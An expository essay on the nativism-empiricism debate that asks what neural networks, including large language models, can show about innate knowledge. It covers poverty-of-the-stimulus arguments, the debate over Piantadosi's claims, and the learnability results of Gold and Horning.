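# What neural networks can show about innateness: existence proofs and necessity claims

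## What the dispute over innateness is about

Nativism and empiricism are rival accounts of where the abilities and knowledge of humans and other animals come from. Nativists hold that a given competence, such as a grasp of grammar or the expectation that a hidden object still exists, depends on innate structure specific to its subject matter. Empiricists hold that the animal acquires the competence from experience, through general-purpose ways of learning. Dupre's *Innateness and Language* recounts that Descartes and Leibniz argued that some knowledge, of God or mathematics for example, is in some way independent of the senses, while Locke and Hume traced all knowledge back to them. Those philosophers cared as much about what justifies a belief as about how a person acquires it. The linguist Noam Chomsky did the most to turn the dispute into an empirical one about development, which linguists,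 psychologists and biologists now debate.

Artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples, are a newer source of evidence. Some have learned abilities that nativists had called innate, including parts of grammar, object permanence and a sense of number. Both sides agree that some things are innate, and what these results show about a child or a chick depends first on what the two sides disagree about.

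### What both sides accept

Margolis and Laurence's *In Defense of Nativism* points out that nativists and empiricists usually agree that something innate explains why human beings learn about the world and rocks do not. It quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who remarked that even the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". Behaviourists, the strictest empiricists of twentieth-century psychology, explained behaviour by conditioning, but conditioning only works on an animal that already has needs, senses, reflexes and a tendency to attend to some things more than others.

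Nativists and empiricists disagree about what this innate equipment is like. Margolis and Laurence use the term "acquisition base" for the psychological mechanisms that ultimately explain everything a creature acquires and that no psychological process produced. Empiricists hold that the base is small and domain-general, so the same mechanisms that learn a language also learn about hidden objects. Nativists hold that it also contains many domain-specific mechanisms, each dedicated to one subject matter. A nativist about faces, for example, holds that people learn new faces through a system separate from the one that handles other objects. Nativists can therefore accept a great deal of learning, but they deny that general-purpose mechanisms do all of it.

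A mechanism can be specialised without being innate. Margolis and Laurence (2023) observe in *Making sense of domain specificity* that chess expertise is domain-specific, yet it takes long practice. An empiricist can accept any number of specialised systems in the adult mind, provided that general learning built them. Nativists and empiricists disagree about specialised systems that learning did not build.

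A theory can also be empiricist about one competence and nativist about another. The psychologist Michael Tomasello explains language by a rich set of innate systems for pattern recognition, attention, collaboration and reading other minds. Dupre classes this as an empiricist theory of language because none of those systems is dedicated to language. But the system for reading minds is dedicated to a particular subject, so the same theory could well be nativist about how people understand other minds.

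Critics of empiricism sometimes draw the line elsewhere. Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, discusses a formula from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a nativist:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for algorithms, *r* for formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In Marcus's version of empiricism, *r* and *k* are zero, *a* is close to nothing and experience accounts for the rest. Buckner replies that nearly all influential empiricists have accepted more innate structure than this. A network with elaborate learning machinery and no built-in knowledge is therefore a fair model of Buckner's empiricism, but it has more innate structure than Marcus's version allows.

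### Four meanings of "innate"

The word "innate" causes confusion because researchers use it in different senses. In 1991 the biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six, among them present at birth, shared by all members of a species, adapted over evolution and not learned. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later found twenty-six candidate definitions. They complain that researchers switch between meanings, showing that a trait is present at birth, calling it innate, and then concluding without further evidence that the environment cannot affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) sets out this complaint at length. Four of the meanings matter for comparing animals with networks.

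In the everyday sense, an innate trait is one that is **present at birth**. Presence at birth is not necessary for innateness, because people readily count the changes of puberty as innate even though they arrive a decade or more later. It is not sufficient either, because fetuses learn. In *Fetal sensitivity to properties of maternal speech and language*, fetuses heard a recording of either their mother or a female stranger reading a passage, followed by a new speaker or a new language. Their heart rates responded to the novelty when the speaker changed to the mother and when the language changed to a foreign one. A baby who recognises the mother's voice on the first day of life may therefore have learned it before birth.

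Learning can begin before birth, which makes it hard to tell from a newborn's behavior what is innate. Human hearing starts to work three or four months before birth, so an infant tested in the delivery room has already had some experience. Experimenters who work with newly hatched or newborn animals face the same problem and have to ask what the animal could have experienced in the egg or the womb.

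The philosopher Richard Samuels proposed that a trait is innate if **no psychological process**, such as perception, inference or conditioning, explains how the creature acquired it. Any explanation belongs to biology. But a brain injury can produce traits that fit this definition and that nobody would call innate. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, reportedly acquired new personality traits when an iron rod went through his skull. Samuels therefore added that the trait must develop under normal conditions for the species, which leaves open what counts as normal. Mallon and Weinberg, in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, argue that the definition still counts too many traits as innate.

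**Developing stably across environments.** On this view, a trait is innate if it emerges in every environment within some range. A refinement, canalization, requires that development be buffered against environmental changes. The philosopher Stephen Stich gave the standard counterexample, the belief that water quenches thirst, which people everywhere acquire but seem to learn. A trait can also be stable when one factor changes but not when another does. The song of the male brown-headed cowbird depends rather little on the songs of other males and a good deal on how females respond during courtship, while song sparrows are highly sensitive to the songs of other males. Which bird's song counts as more innate depends on which factor a researcher varies, so a claim of stability needs to specify the environments it covers.

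**Not explained by attunement to the environment.** Dupre counts a trait as innate to the extent that its structure does not come from features of the environment that the creature picks up through perception. The trait may appear late, and experience may trigger it, as long as experience does not shape it. Margolis and Laurence take an example from the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, who raised squirrels away from other squirrels and without solid objects to handle. When the squirrels were first given nuts, they went through the full burying routine, digging at a hard floor and patting down earth that was not there, though they had never seen anything they could have copied it from. Khalidi (2015), in *Innateness as a natural cognitive kind*, defends a closely related definition that compares the information in the input with the richness of the resulting capacity. The less information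 the capacity needs from the input, the more innate it is.

The last of these senses applies best to networks. In short, innate means not acquired by learning from the environment. This definition leaves open whether the innate part is specific to a domain, which Dupre adds as a separate condition for nativism. It is also purely negative. In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) raise this problem against the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, a leading nativist, arguing that calling knowledge the innate product of evolution does not explain how it develops in the individual. Some critics would drop the word "innate". Khalidi replies that, at least in the study of cognition, early onset, stability and absence of learning tend to occur together. Even if he is right, evidence for one of them is only indirect evidence for the others.

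### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection carries a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The *x*'s are the incoming signals, the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is one more adjustable number and *y* is the unit's output. The first units receive raw data, such as the brightness of each point in an image, and the last units give the network's answer. The network's architecture is the number of units, how they are arranged in layers and which units connect to which.

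Suppose a researcher trains a network to predict the next frame of a video in which balls roll around and pass behind screens.

1. The researcher fixes the architecture and usually gives the weights small random values. The first predictions are noise.
2. The researcher chooses an objective, a measure of error for the network to reduce. Here it could be the average squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one. Call this error *L*.
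3. The network receives some frames and makes a prediction, and the program computes *L*.
4. The learning rule works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w. The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 on further examples, often millions of times.

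The researcher then stops adjusting the weights and tests the network on new cases, which is essential because a large network can score well on its training examples by memorising them. For hidden objects, the test might use videos with new balls and screens, and in some of them the ball vanishes while out of sight. If the network's error jumps when the screen lifts on an empty space but stays low when the ball is there, something in its weights works like an expectation that the ball persists.

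The network's starting state, before training, consists of its architecture, initial weights, learning rule and objective. The video is its experience, and the trained weights are the outcome. The starting state corresponds to an animal's acquisition base, but a researcher can list what is in it, and nobody has such a list for an infant. Even with random initial weights, the network is not a blank slate, because its architecture, learning rule and objective already favour some solutions over others.

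### What a modeller can build in

The fullest early attempt to map innateness onto networks came from a group of developmental psychologists and modellers. Elman, Bates, Johnson and colleagues (1996), in *Rethinking Innateness*, separated three levels at which innate constraints could act. Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*, later listed examples of each in brains and in networks, some of which appear here:

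| Level | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | The exact pattern of synapses between neurons | Weights that the modeller sets by hand before training |
| Architecture | Types of neuron, layering within a region, pathways between regions | Activation function, learning rule, number of layers, separate channels for input and output |
| Timing | Schedules of cell division and of the growth and loss of synapses | Order in which examples arrive, units added during training, learning rates that change |

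This scheme has no separate row for the objective, although the objective is as much a part of the starting state as the learning rule is.

Elman and colleagues argue that only the first level could hold detailed ready-made knowledge of subjects such as grammar or physics, and that it probably holds none for higher cognition. Elman's later paper gives two reasons. First, when experimenters transplanted pieces of fetal cortex in animals to a new region, or rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, the tissue took on properties suited to its new input. Second, by one estimate, a full description of the adult human body would take about 5 × 10²⁸ bits, and the genome holds about 10⁹.

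Both points count against the idea that the genome specifies the cortex synapse by synapse. They count much less against nativism as Margolis and Laurence define it, since an innate architecture or timetable could still favour one subject matter over others. Elman and colleagues concede much of this. They write, "We are not empiricists," and allow that architecture and timing might strongly favour the emergence of particular knowledge, but they decline to call that knowledge innate.

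Their more lasting point is that a specialised outcome need not have a specialised cause. A child may acquire abilities peculiar to grammar by means that are not specific to grammar. They suggest that networks are useful here because a modeller can find out how much specific content must be built in, and at which level, before a network learns in something like the way humans do.

### Three claims about one ability

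Object permanence is the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants construct it by exploring the world. A 1985 experiment on five-month-olds by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman challenged that view. According to Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, the infants watched a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a block in its path. In one scene, the screen rose, hid the block and stopped against it. In the other, the experimenters secretly removed the block, and the screen swung all the way over. The infants looked longer at the second scene, as if it surprised them. The psychologist Susan Carey infers that the concept of an object is innate, because infants so young have had no chance to learn it by exploring. This is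 a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which infers innate structure from a shortfall in experience. Other researchers have studied the question in newly hatched chicks, whose visual experience an experimenter can control from the start.

Discussions of such results easily run together three separate claims:

- **Object permanence can be learned.** Some learner with no innate structure specific to objects can acquire it from some body of experience. A single working case, an existence proof, establishes this.
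- **Object permanence is impossible without a given innate endowment.** No learner that lacks the endowment could acquire it from the experience an infant has. This is a necessity claim.
- **Object permanence is in fact innate in human infants.** This is an origin claim, and so is its rival, that infants in fact learn it. Both concern what happens in one particular species.

If a network trained only on video, with nothing about objects built in, learned to expect hidden balls to persist, it would prove the learnability claim. It would also refute the necessity claim, provided that its training data were no richer than an infant's experience. The origin claim could still be true, because learning takes time and, as Cain notes, can be dangerous when survival depends on the knowledge. A young animal that could learn that a predator behind a bush is still there may do better to expect this from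 the start.

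## What a trained network's success proves and what it leaves open

The most influential argument for innateness concerns language and rests on a necessity claim. Chomsky argued that children know things about their language that they could not have learned from the speech around them, so they must be born with part of that knowledge. Networks now learn many of the same things from text. Their success weakens Chomsky's argument much more than it weakens the view that some knowledge of language is innate.

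### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, premise by premise

Dupre breaks the argument into five premises. T stands for the target, the piece of knowledge whose origin is in question.

1. Children acquire T.
2. They have certain data to learn from, namely the utterances they hear and perhaps the situations in which they hear them.
3. They have certain domain-general learning mechanisms, such as statistical inference.
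4. Those mechanisms could not produce T from those data. (It follows that something innate helps to produce T.)
5. The innate contribution is specific to language.

The conclusion is that children have innate equipment dedicated to language.

Chomsky's most famous example is the rule for turning an English statement into a yes-or-no question. The auxiliary verb moves to the front, so "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" At least three rules would produce this question, and they give different results only when the statement contains a second auxiliary, as in "The man who is tall is in the room."

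| Rule | Questions the rule allows |
|---|---|
| Move any auxiliary | "Is the man who is tall in the room?" and "Is the man who tall is in the room?" |
| Move the first auxiliary | "Is the man who tall is in the room?" |
| Move the main auxiliary | "Is the man who is tall in the room?" |

English speakers follow the last rule. The main auxiliary belongs to the sentence as a whole, while the other "is" sits in a clause inside the subject. Speakers cannot find the main auxiliary by counting words, because a subject can be any length. Chomsky inferred that rules of grammar depend on the structure of a sentence rather than the bare order of its words. Linguists call this principle structure dependence, and it is the target T.

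Chomsky asserted that a person may go through much of life without hearing a question like the one about the tall man, though others dispute this. A child who hears only "Is the man tall?" has evidence that fits all three rules. Moving the first auxiliary requires only a sense of word order, which is useful for many other tasks, and Chomsky considered it the simpler rule. A general-purpose learner should therefore adopt it and say "Is the man who tall is in the room?" According to Dupre, children never make this mistake. Since "main auxiliary" is a grammatical notion, children's preference for the right rule seems specific to grammar.

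That last step is open to doubt even without evidence from networks. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, point out that people also use nested structures in music and in sorting things into categories. Chomsky himself later suggested that the ability to build such structures evolved mainly for abstract thought and was then used for language. If so, a child might favour structural rules because it favours nested structure in general, and an empiricist could accept that explanation.

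The schema also applies to many other targets. Adults know that "What will Selim sell his car and?" is not a possible question, although "What will Selim sell?" is fine. Children hear the sentences people say but are not given a list of the ones people avoid. An empiricist who wants to reject linguistic nativism altogether needs, as Dupre stresses, an answer for every such target, and a network that masters the English question rule addresses only one.

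### The premise that a network removes

Suppose a network with no built-in grammar trains on the kind of speech children hear and then prefers "Is the man who is tall in the room?" to the faulty version. Then general mechanisms can learn the rule from such data, and premise 4 is false for this rule.

The argument then gives no reason to believe or disbelieve its conclusion. Someone might argue that Anna must have come to the island by ferry because there is no bridge. If there turns out to be a bridge, the argument fails, but Anna may still have come by ferry. Similarly, children may have structure dependence built in even though they could have learned it.

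Some apparent successes do not even remove premise 4, because the network may have memorised its answers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which passes for intelligent by looking up replies that its makers wrote in advance. Networks can do something similar, since they can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when researchers assigned those labels at random. Millière and Buckner argue that language models can also blend patterns from their training text into something new. Even so, a test of the question rule has to use sentences that the network has not read.

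There is also a gap between what a speaker says and what a speaker knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* emphasises that the argument is about knowledge, which linguists call competence, and that a network could produce the right questions by some quite different route. Researchers have three ways to investigate:

- **Behavioural tests** compare the probabilities that the network assigns to good and bad continuations of a sentence.
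- **Probing** trains a second model to read a grammatical property, such as whether the subject is singular, from the first network's internal activity.
- **Intervention** alters that activity to see whether the network's choice of verb changes with it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is sceptical that a network's knowledge of language will match a speaker's. Text reflects everything that influences speech, including the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the most compact summary of this mixture need not contain the grammar that linguists attribute to speakers. Warstadt and Bowman answer that researchers can still work out what a network knows and compare it with what people know.

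How much this objection matters depends on how a nativist describes the target, T. If T is the ability to tell good questions from bad ones, a network's behaviour on new sentences is enough to show that a learner can acquire it. If T is a particular system of mental rules, behaviour is not enough, but premise 1 then also needs evidence that children acquire that system and not merely the ability.

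### What each kind of nativist stands to lose

In 1990, when neural networks managed small tasks such as forming the past tenses of English verbs, the philosophers Ramsey and Stich asked what would follow if networks one day matched a child at learning language. *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism* distinguishes three versions of Chomsky's argument, each with a stronger conclusion than the one before.

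The weakest conclusion is **minimal nativism**, the claim that children have an innate learning mechanism that strongly favours some grammars over others. Any sample of speech fits indefinitely many grammars, which differ on sentences outside the sample. Yet children who hear different samples end up with much the same grammar, while a puppy or a video recorder in the same room ends up with none, so something in the child must select among the possible grammars.

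A successful network cannot refute minimal nativism, the claim that language learners must start with a strong bias, because the network needs one too. Indefinitely many settings of its weights would fit the training text but give different results for new sentences. If training reliably produces a setting that matches human judgments of new sentences, the network has a strong bias of its own. Ramsey and Stich call the argument for minimal nativism "entirely conclusive". Empiricists also accept the conclusion, so it does little to settle their dispute with nativists.

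**Anti-empiricism** is the further claim that the child's bias is of a kind that no empiricist theory allows. To rule out all such theories at once, Chomsky imagined a competent scientist who has to work out the grammar from the child's data without learning the language. She may consider any hypothesis and prefer simple ones. If even she could not reliably find the right grammar, no mind of the kind empiricists describe could.

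Linguists try to show that she would fail by looking for pairs of grammars that are equally simple and treat everything a child is likely to hear the same way, but differ on something rare. One proposed pair differs on the sentence "She told me three funny stories, but I didn't like the one about Max." Speakers know that "the one" can mean either "the story" or "the funny story". One of the grammars allows only the first reading, and some children probably never hear anything that rules that grammar out.

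This argument compares grammars, so it would fail if the adult mind turned out to work like a network with no explicit grammar. Ramsey and Stich think a nativist could rebuild it using pairs of networks that are equally simple and differ only on rare sentences. Nobody had looked for such pairs by 1990, so anti-empiricism would become an open question.

Part of that question is about what "empiricist" means. Backpropagation, the usual procedure for calculating how to change a network's weights, looks empiricist because it resembles older theories of conditioning. But by Chomsky's test, it would not count as empiricist if it reliably succeeded where the competent scientist fails. Ramsey and Stich think it matters very little which side uses the word.

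**Rationalism** is the strongest of the three conclusions. It holds that the child's biases are specific to language, which makes it nativism in Margolis and Laurence's sense. Chomsky supported it by saying nobody had a serious alternative. A network that learned language would be one, especially since backpropagation has also trained networks to distinguish the sonar echoes of rocks from those of undersea mines. Ramsey and Stich offer rationalists no replacement argument.

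But rationalism could still be true if the only networks that match a child need an architecture or tuning made for language.

If a general-purpose network with no tuning for language matched the child, it would show that language-specific biases are dispensable. Evolution may have given children those biases anyway. Ramsey and Stich write that some imaginable network successes would show rationalism to be false, but this goes too far unless children learn the way the network does.

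### When a result carries over to children

A network can also learn something that a child could not, because it has advantages the child lacks. Warstadt and Bowman explain when a network's success tells us what children can learn. They describe each learner by its learning environment and its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. An advantage is anything in either that makes success more likely. To test whether children need a particular advantage, researchers train a network without it, for instance by removing one kind of sentence from the training text. If the network still succeeds, and has no other advantage over a child, a child should be able to succeed without it too.

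The network's data must therefore be no better than a child's, and its starting state must not favour the right answer more than a child's does. The network may be worse off than the child in any respect, since success despite a disadvantage is more convincing. Failure is harder to interpret because the disadvantage may be the cause.

Most well-known language models violate the first condition by a wide margin. Warstadt and Bowman use estimates that a child hears 2 to 11 million words a year, or tens of millions to a hundred million by puberty. BERT, a Google model from 2018, trained on about 3.3 billion words, and OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 trained on about 200 billion, or some 20,000 years of human listening. More recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training text is also mostly edited writing, with punctuation that marks the boundaries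 of phrases and sentences.

Children have their own advantages over a text-only network, because they see and touch what people are talking about, hear intonation, and get replies. Warstadt and Bowman assume that these advantages can only help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is more cautious, because a learner has to process extra information before using it, and a richer scene leaves more hypotheses to sort through. A text-only network may therefore have an easier job in one respect.

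The second condition is harder to check. Warstadt and Bowman give a formal measure of a learner's innate advantage:

A(L, H\*) = Σ P(e), summed over every environment e for which L(e) is in H\*

Here *L* is the learner, *e* is an environment it might grow up in, *P(e)* is the probability of that environment, and *L(e)* is the generalisation the learner reaches there. *H\** is the set of generalisations that would pass as human. The sum is the probability that the learner reaches a generalisation in *H\**. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of childhood. A learner that reaches the right question rule in nine of them has an advantage of 0.9, and one that reaches it in three has an advantage of 0.3.

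Nobody can calculate this figure for children, because that would require knowing how they generalise across many environments, which is much of what researchers want to find out. Warstadt and Bowman rely on judgement instead. They expect an untrained network to be less biased towards human-like grammar than an infant is, since the same architectures learn many things besides language, but they concede this is not certain.

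A network can show that language-specific biases are unnecessary even if it has general biases, as long as it has no language-specific ones and its general biases are no stronger than a human's. Its flexibility doesn't count as an unfair advantage. A learner that can represent only a few kinds of grammar, including English-like ones, may be better placed than a learner that can represent almost anything.

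### How far belief in innateness should fall

A small calculation shows how much a network's success should change someone's mind. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Let *u* be the probability that a child could not learn the competence from the experience available. Let *i* be the probability that the competence is innate if a child could learn it. If a child could not learn it, it must be innate, because children do have it. So:

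P(innate) = u + (1 − u) × i

Suppose that *u* is 0.5 and *i* is 0.4. Belief in innateness is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If a network that meets both of Warstadt and Bowman's conditions then learns the competence, *u* drops to zero and belief in innateness falls to 0.40.

Suppose instead that independent evidence has already raised *i* to 0.95. An example is the squirrels that buried nuts without ever having seen it done, since this evidence does not depend on whether a squirrel could have learned the routine. Belief then starts at 0.975 and falls only to 0.95.

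| | Probability of unlearnability (u) | Probability of innateness if learnable (i) | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little other evidence | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Strong independent evidence | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.95 |

The fall is *u* × (1 − *i*), so it is large only when people had good reason to think the competence unlearnable and little other reason to think it innate. A network that doesn't meet the conditions has a smaller effect. For example, a network trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears might lower *u* only from 0.5 to 0.4, in which case belief in the first case would fall from 0.70 to 0.64.

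The effect therefore depends on how much of the nativist case rested on unlearnability, and for language much of it did. Dupre considers the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument the most powerful one for linguistic nativism, and considers other evidence, such as the speed of language learning and critical periods, suggestive but inconclusive. Language models are a bigger threat to the case of a nativist who agrees with Dupre than to that of one who gives the other evidence more weight.

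### Do language models refute Chomsky?

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi (2024) argues that language models learned grammar without any of the innate principles that generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, had called necessary. In an earlier draft, he went further and wrote that the models undermine "virtually every strong claim" for the innateness of language. In the published abstract, he writes only that they undermine strong claims.

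In early 2023, Piantadosi tested ChatGPT on the question rule with the statement "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain." ChatGPT correctly answered, "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?" One such answer proves little, but Piantadosi also cites more rigorous tests of earlier models.

Piantadosi's case is strongest against claims of impossibility. He quotes a syntax textbook that says it proves parts of syntax must be innate because no one can learn an infinite, productive system. Language models are good evidence against any claim that sweeping, regardless of what learnability theorems show under their own assumptions. The amount of training text matters for the narrower claim that a child could not learn grammar from the data a child gets. Piantadosi grants that it will be important to test networks on human-sized datasets. He expects them to do well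 because he thinks most of the extra text models train on goes into learning about meaning and the world, and rather little into syntax.

Piantadosi also attacks premise 1. The puzzle about which "is" to move arises only if speakers make questions out of statements, and he doubts that language models do. If people don't either, Chomsky misdescribed what children learn. This may be right, but people still reject "Is the man who tall is in the room?", and a theory without the movement rule has to explain why.

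In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz reply that Piantadosi faces a dilemma. Networks that succeed after reading vastly more than a child hears do not explain how children learn language from so little. If networks one day succeed with a child's data, it will be because their design already favours the right grammars. Kodner and his colleagues ask what such biases would be if not a form of Universal Grammar, Chomsky's name for the innate endowment for language.

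The first half of the reply is a sound criticism of the large models, but the second half proves less than it appears to. A network that learns from little data must have strong biases, which establishes only minimal nativism. Piantadosi answers, correctly, that the real question is whether the biases are specific to language and take the form Chomsky proposed. Kodner and colleagues are also right that nobody should assume a network's biases are weak just because nobody has identified them.

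They also compare language models to airplanes, from which we learn little about how birds fly. The comparison suits an existence proof well because an airplane shows that a heavy machine can fly without flapping its wings. That refutes the argument that birds must flap because nothing else could work, even though birds do in fact flap.

The linguist Roni Katzir replied with a different kind of evidence, patterns that hold across languages. To check whether most dogs bark, a person needs to look only at dogs, and Katzir argues that words such as "every" and "most" generally work this way in all languages. Another pattern is that no known language has sound patterns that work like palindromes. If innate biases explain these patterns, the patterns support nativism and would raise *i* in the calculation above, even if a network can learn English perfectly well.

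Piantadosi responds that more general causes could explain the same patterns. Limits on memory might account for the missing palindromes, and monkeys and crows also show hierarchical behaviour, which suggests that the capacity for hierarchy is not specific to syntax. These explanations are possible, but he does not show that they are correct. The success of language models does not help us choose between them and Katzir's.

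Other critics object that language models learn too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a dispute over "impossible" languages, which break the patterns of all known human languages, for example by reversing the word order of every sentence. Some linguists argue that a system that learns these as well as English cannot be much like a child. But Julie Kallini and colleagues found that language models learn languages that follow human patterns more easily. That makes the models more like people, but it also suggests that they may have a helpful bias built in. An empiricist would have to show that the difference comes from something general, such as the way a network compresses information.

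In a shorter reply, Jonathan Rawski and Lucie Baumont accuse Piantadosi of a logical fallacy, since a model can behave like people without working like them. Piantadosi answers that science rarely proceeds by deduction and that successful predictions make a theory more probable. That is true, but a prediction favours one theory over another only if the other predicts something different. A child would ask about the accordion correctly whether its grammar was innate or learned.

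Some generative linguists concede part of the case. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, calls Piantadosi's attack ruthless but deserved, and counts the evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus hypothesis among the points that partly support the attack. This is consistent with everything above, because a nativist can drop one argument for innateness and still look for a better one.

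### Does deep learning make empiricism more plausible?

Buckner makes the more careful claim that the achievements of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) "substantially increase the plausibility" of a moderate empiricism about the mind. On this view, rational thought requires innate faculties but not innate theories or concepts. The *Review of Cameron J. Buckner’s From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* says that by faculties Buckner means several general learning systems that work together, rather than one master algorithm.

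A trained network's success is better evidence that empiricism is plausible than that nativism is false. Critics have long accused empiricists of appealing to magic at crucial points, where Locke or Hume says that the mind performs some operation without explaining how. A working network can supply a mechanism, which removes a real objection. Anyone who thought no such mechanism could exist should now find empiricism more plausible.

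But Buckner claims both that minds can achieve rational thought without innate concepts and that humans and many animals do. Networks directly support the first claim, but they support the second only to the extent that doubts about the first were a reason to doubt it. "Substantially" is also too strong when there is good independent evidence that a competence is innate.

Buckner also proposes approaching the old dispute experimentally. Researchers would build some artificial agents with abstract knowledge programmed in and others with only general capacities for learning, then see which are the most successful or the most human-like. The most successful agent might learn in a way that no child does, so likeness to humans is the relevant standard for studying where human knowledge comes from. Researchers would have to compare how abilities develop as well as the final abilities, because an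 agent that starts with a competence and one that acquires it may be impossible to tell apart once both have it.

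## Mathematical limits on learning

Although one successful network can refute a necessity claim, no number of failed networks can establish one, because the next design might succeed. A theorem about all possible learners could establish one, and some linguists have believed they had such a theorem. Clark and Lappin (2011) quote Kenneth Wexler, who wrote in 1999 that learning theory had shown human grammars to be unlearnable by any mechanism unless their form is seriously constrained. Wexler was apparently relying on results E. Mark Gold published in 1967.

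### Gold's theorem

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences and learning as a guessing game.

- The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from the target language. They may come in any order, with any repetitions, as long as every sentence of the language turns up at least once. Nobody ever tells the learner that something is not a sentence.
- After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is hearing.
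- The learner succeeds if at some point it guesses exactly the right language and never changes its mind again. Gold called this identification in the limit.
- A class of languages is learnable if one learner succeeds on every language in the class, for every permitted sequence.

Gold proved that no learner can be guaranteed to settle on the correct language from example sentences alone if the class of possible languages contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. The standard classes of formal languages, such as the context-free languages, all meet this condition.

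A toy example shows why. Let L₁ contain only the sentence "ha", let L₂ contain "ha" and "ha ha", and let Lₙ contain every laugh of up to *n* syllables. The infinite language L∞ contains laughs of every length. Now imagine an opponent who picks the sentences in order to defeat the learner. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the proof in essentially this way:

1. The opponent repeats "ha" until the learner guesses L₁. If it never does, it has failed on L₁.
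2. She then runs through the sentences of L₂ until the learner guesses L₂, moves on to L₃, and so on.
3. If the learner gets stuck at some stage, she stays with that language for ever, and the learner has failed on it. If it never gets stuck, it changes its guess infinitely often. But the whole sequence then contains every sentence of L∞, so the learner has failed on L∞.

Without L∞ the task would be easy. The learner could always guess the set of sentences it had heard so far, and it would be right once every sentence in the language had appeared. In 1980 Dana Angluin identified exactly what separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones. Each language in a learnable class must have a finite sample of sentences that is not also contained in a smaller language from the class that lies inside the first. L∞ has no such sample, because any finite sample has a longest laugh, so the whole sample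 also fits inside some Lₙ.

The obstacle to learning in Gold's sense is how the languages in a class nest inside one another, not how complex any one of them is. Johnson corrects Elman and colleagues, who had suggested that relative clauses might make a language unlearnable in this sense. Any single language is learnable in this sense, because a learner that always guesses English is right whenever the target is English.

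### From the theorem to innateness

Nativists use Gold's theorem to argue that children must start with innate restrictions on which languages to consider. They reason that a general-purpose learner would have to consider every possible language, and Gold showed that such a learner cannot settle on the right one without being told about its mistakes. They add that children learn language despite getting little correction.

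The theorem covers every learner, including one born with a detailed Universal Grammar, and implies that any learner can identify only some classes of languages. An innate grammar would narrow the class, and so would a limited memory or a general preference for simple patterns.

A learner can have limits that nothing inside it describes. Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, discuss a learner that simply memorises the sentences it hears. It could in principle learn any finite language, but if it hears only 1,000 sentences, it cannot learn a language of a million sentences. Similarly, Clark (2001) suggests in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* that the human languages might just be those that a human learning system can learn.

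Johnson's main objection is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. In the ordinary sense, a language is learnable if almost any normal child in almost any normal surroundings acquires it, or something very close to it, by about the age of five. Neither this sense nor Gold's implies the other, because Gold's learner has unlimited time but must succeed even if an opponent chooses the sentences it hears, which no child has to do. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that causes no problems for people who use calculators.

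### What changes when the assumptions change

Gold's learner can't conclude anything from the absence of a sentence, because the opponent may withhold any sentence for as long as she likes. Ordinary speakers don't do this. Suppose speakers of L∞ laugh for one syllable half the time, two syllables a quarter of the time, three an eighth of the time, and so on. The probability that *n* independent laughs all stop at three syllables or fewer is (7/8)ⁿ, which is about 7 per cent for 20 laughs and less than two in a million for 100. A learner that has heard 100 such short laughs has excellent evidence against L∞, even though nobody has corrected it.

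Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, turned this idea into a general result. In his model, each grammar gives every sentence a probability, and the learner hears sentences drawn independently at random. It scores each grammar *G* against the sample *S* by Bayes' rule:

P(G | S) ∝ P(G) × P(S | G)

The first factor, the prior, is how probable the grammar was before any data came in, and it can favour simple grammars. The second is how probable the grammar makes the sample. In one of Horning's examples, the sample is ten short strings of *a*'s and *b*'s. The simpler of two candidate grammars allows every possible string, but it spreads its probability over so many strings that it fits the sample poorly. The other grammar is slightly more complex and rules some strings out, and it comes out roughly forty times as probable.

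Horning proved that the probability of guessing any grammar but the best one approaches zero as the learner hears more sentences. Almost any prior works as long as it gives the right grammar some probability, since a bad prior only delays learning. Clark later extended the proof to speech in which one sentence depends on another, provided that the long-run frequencies stabilize.

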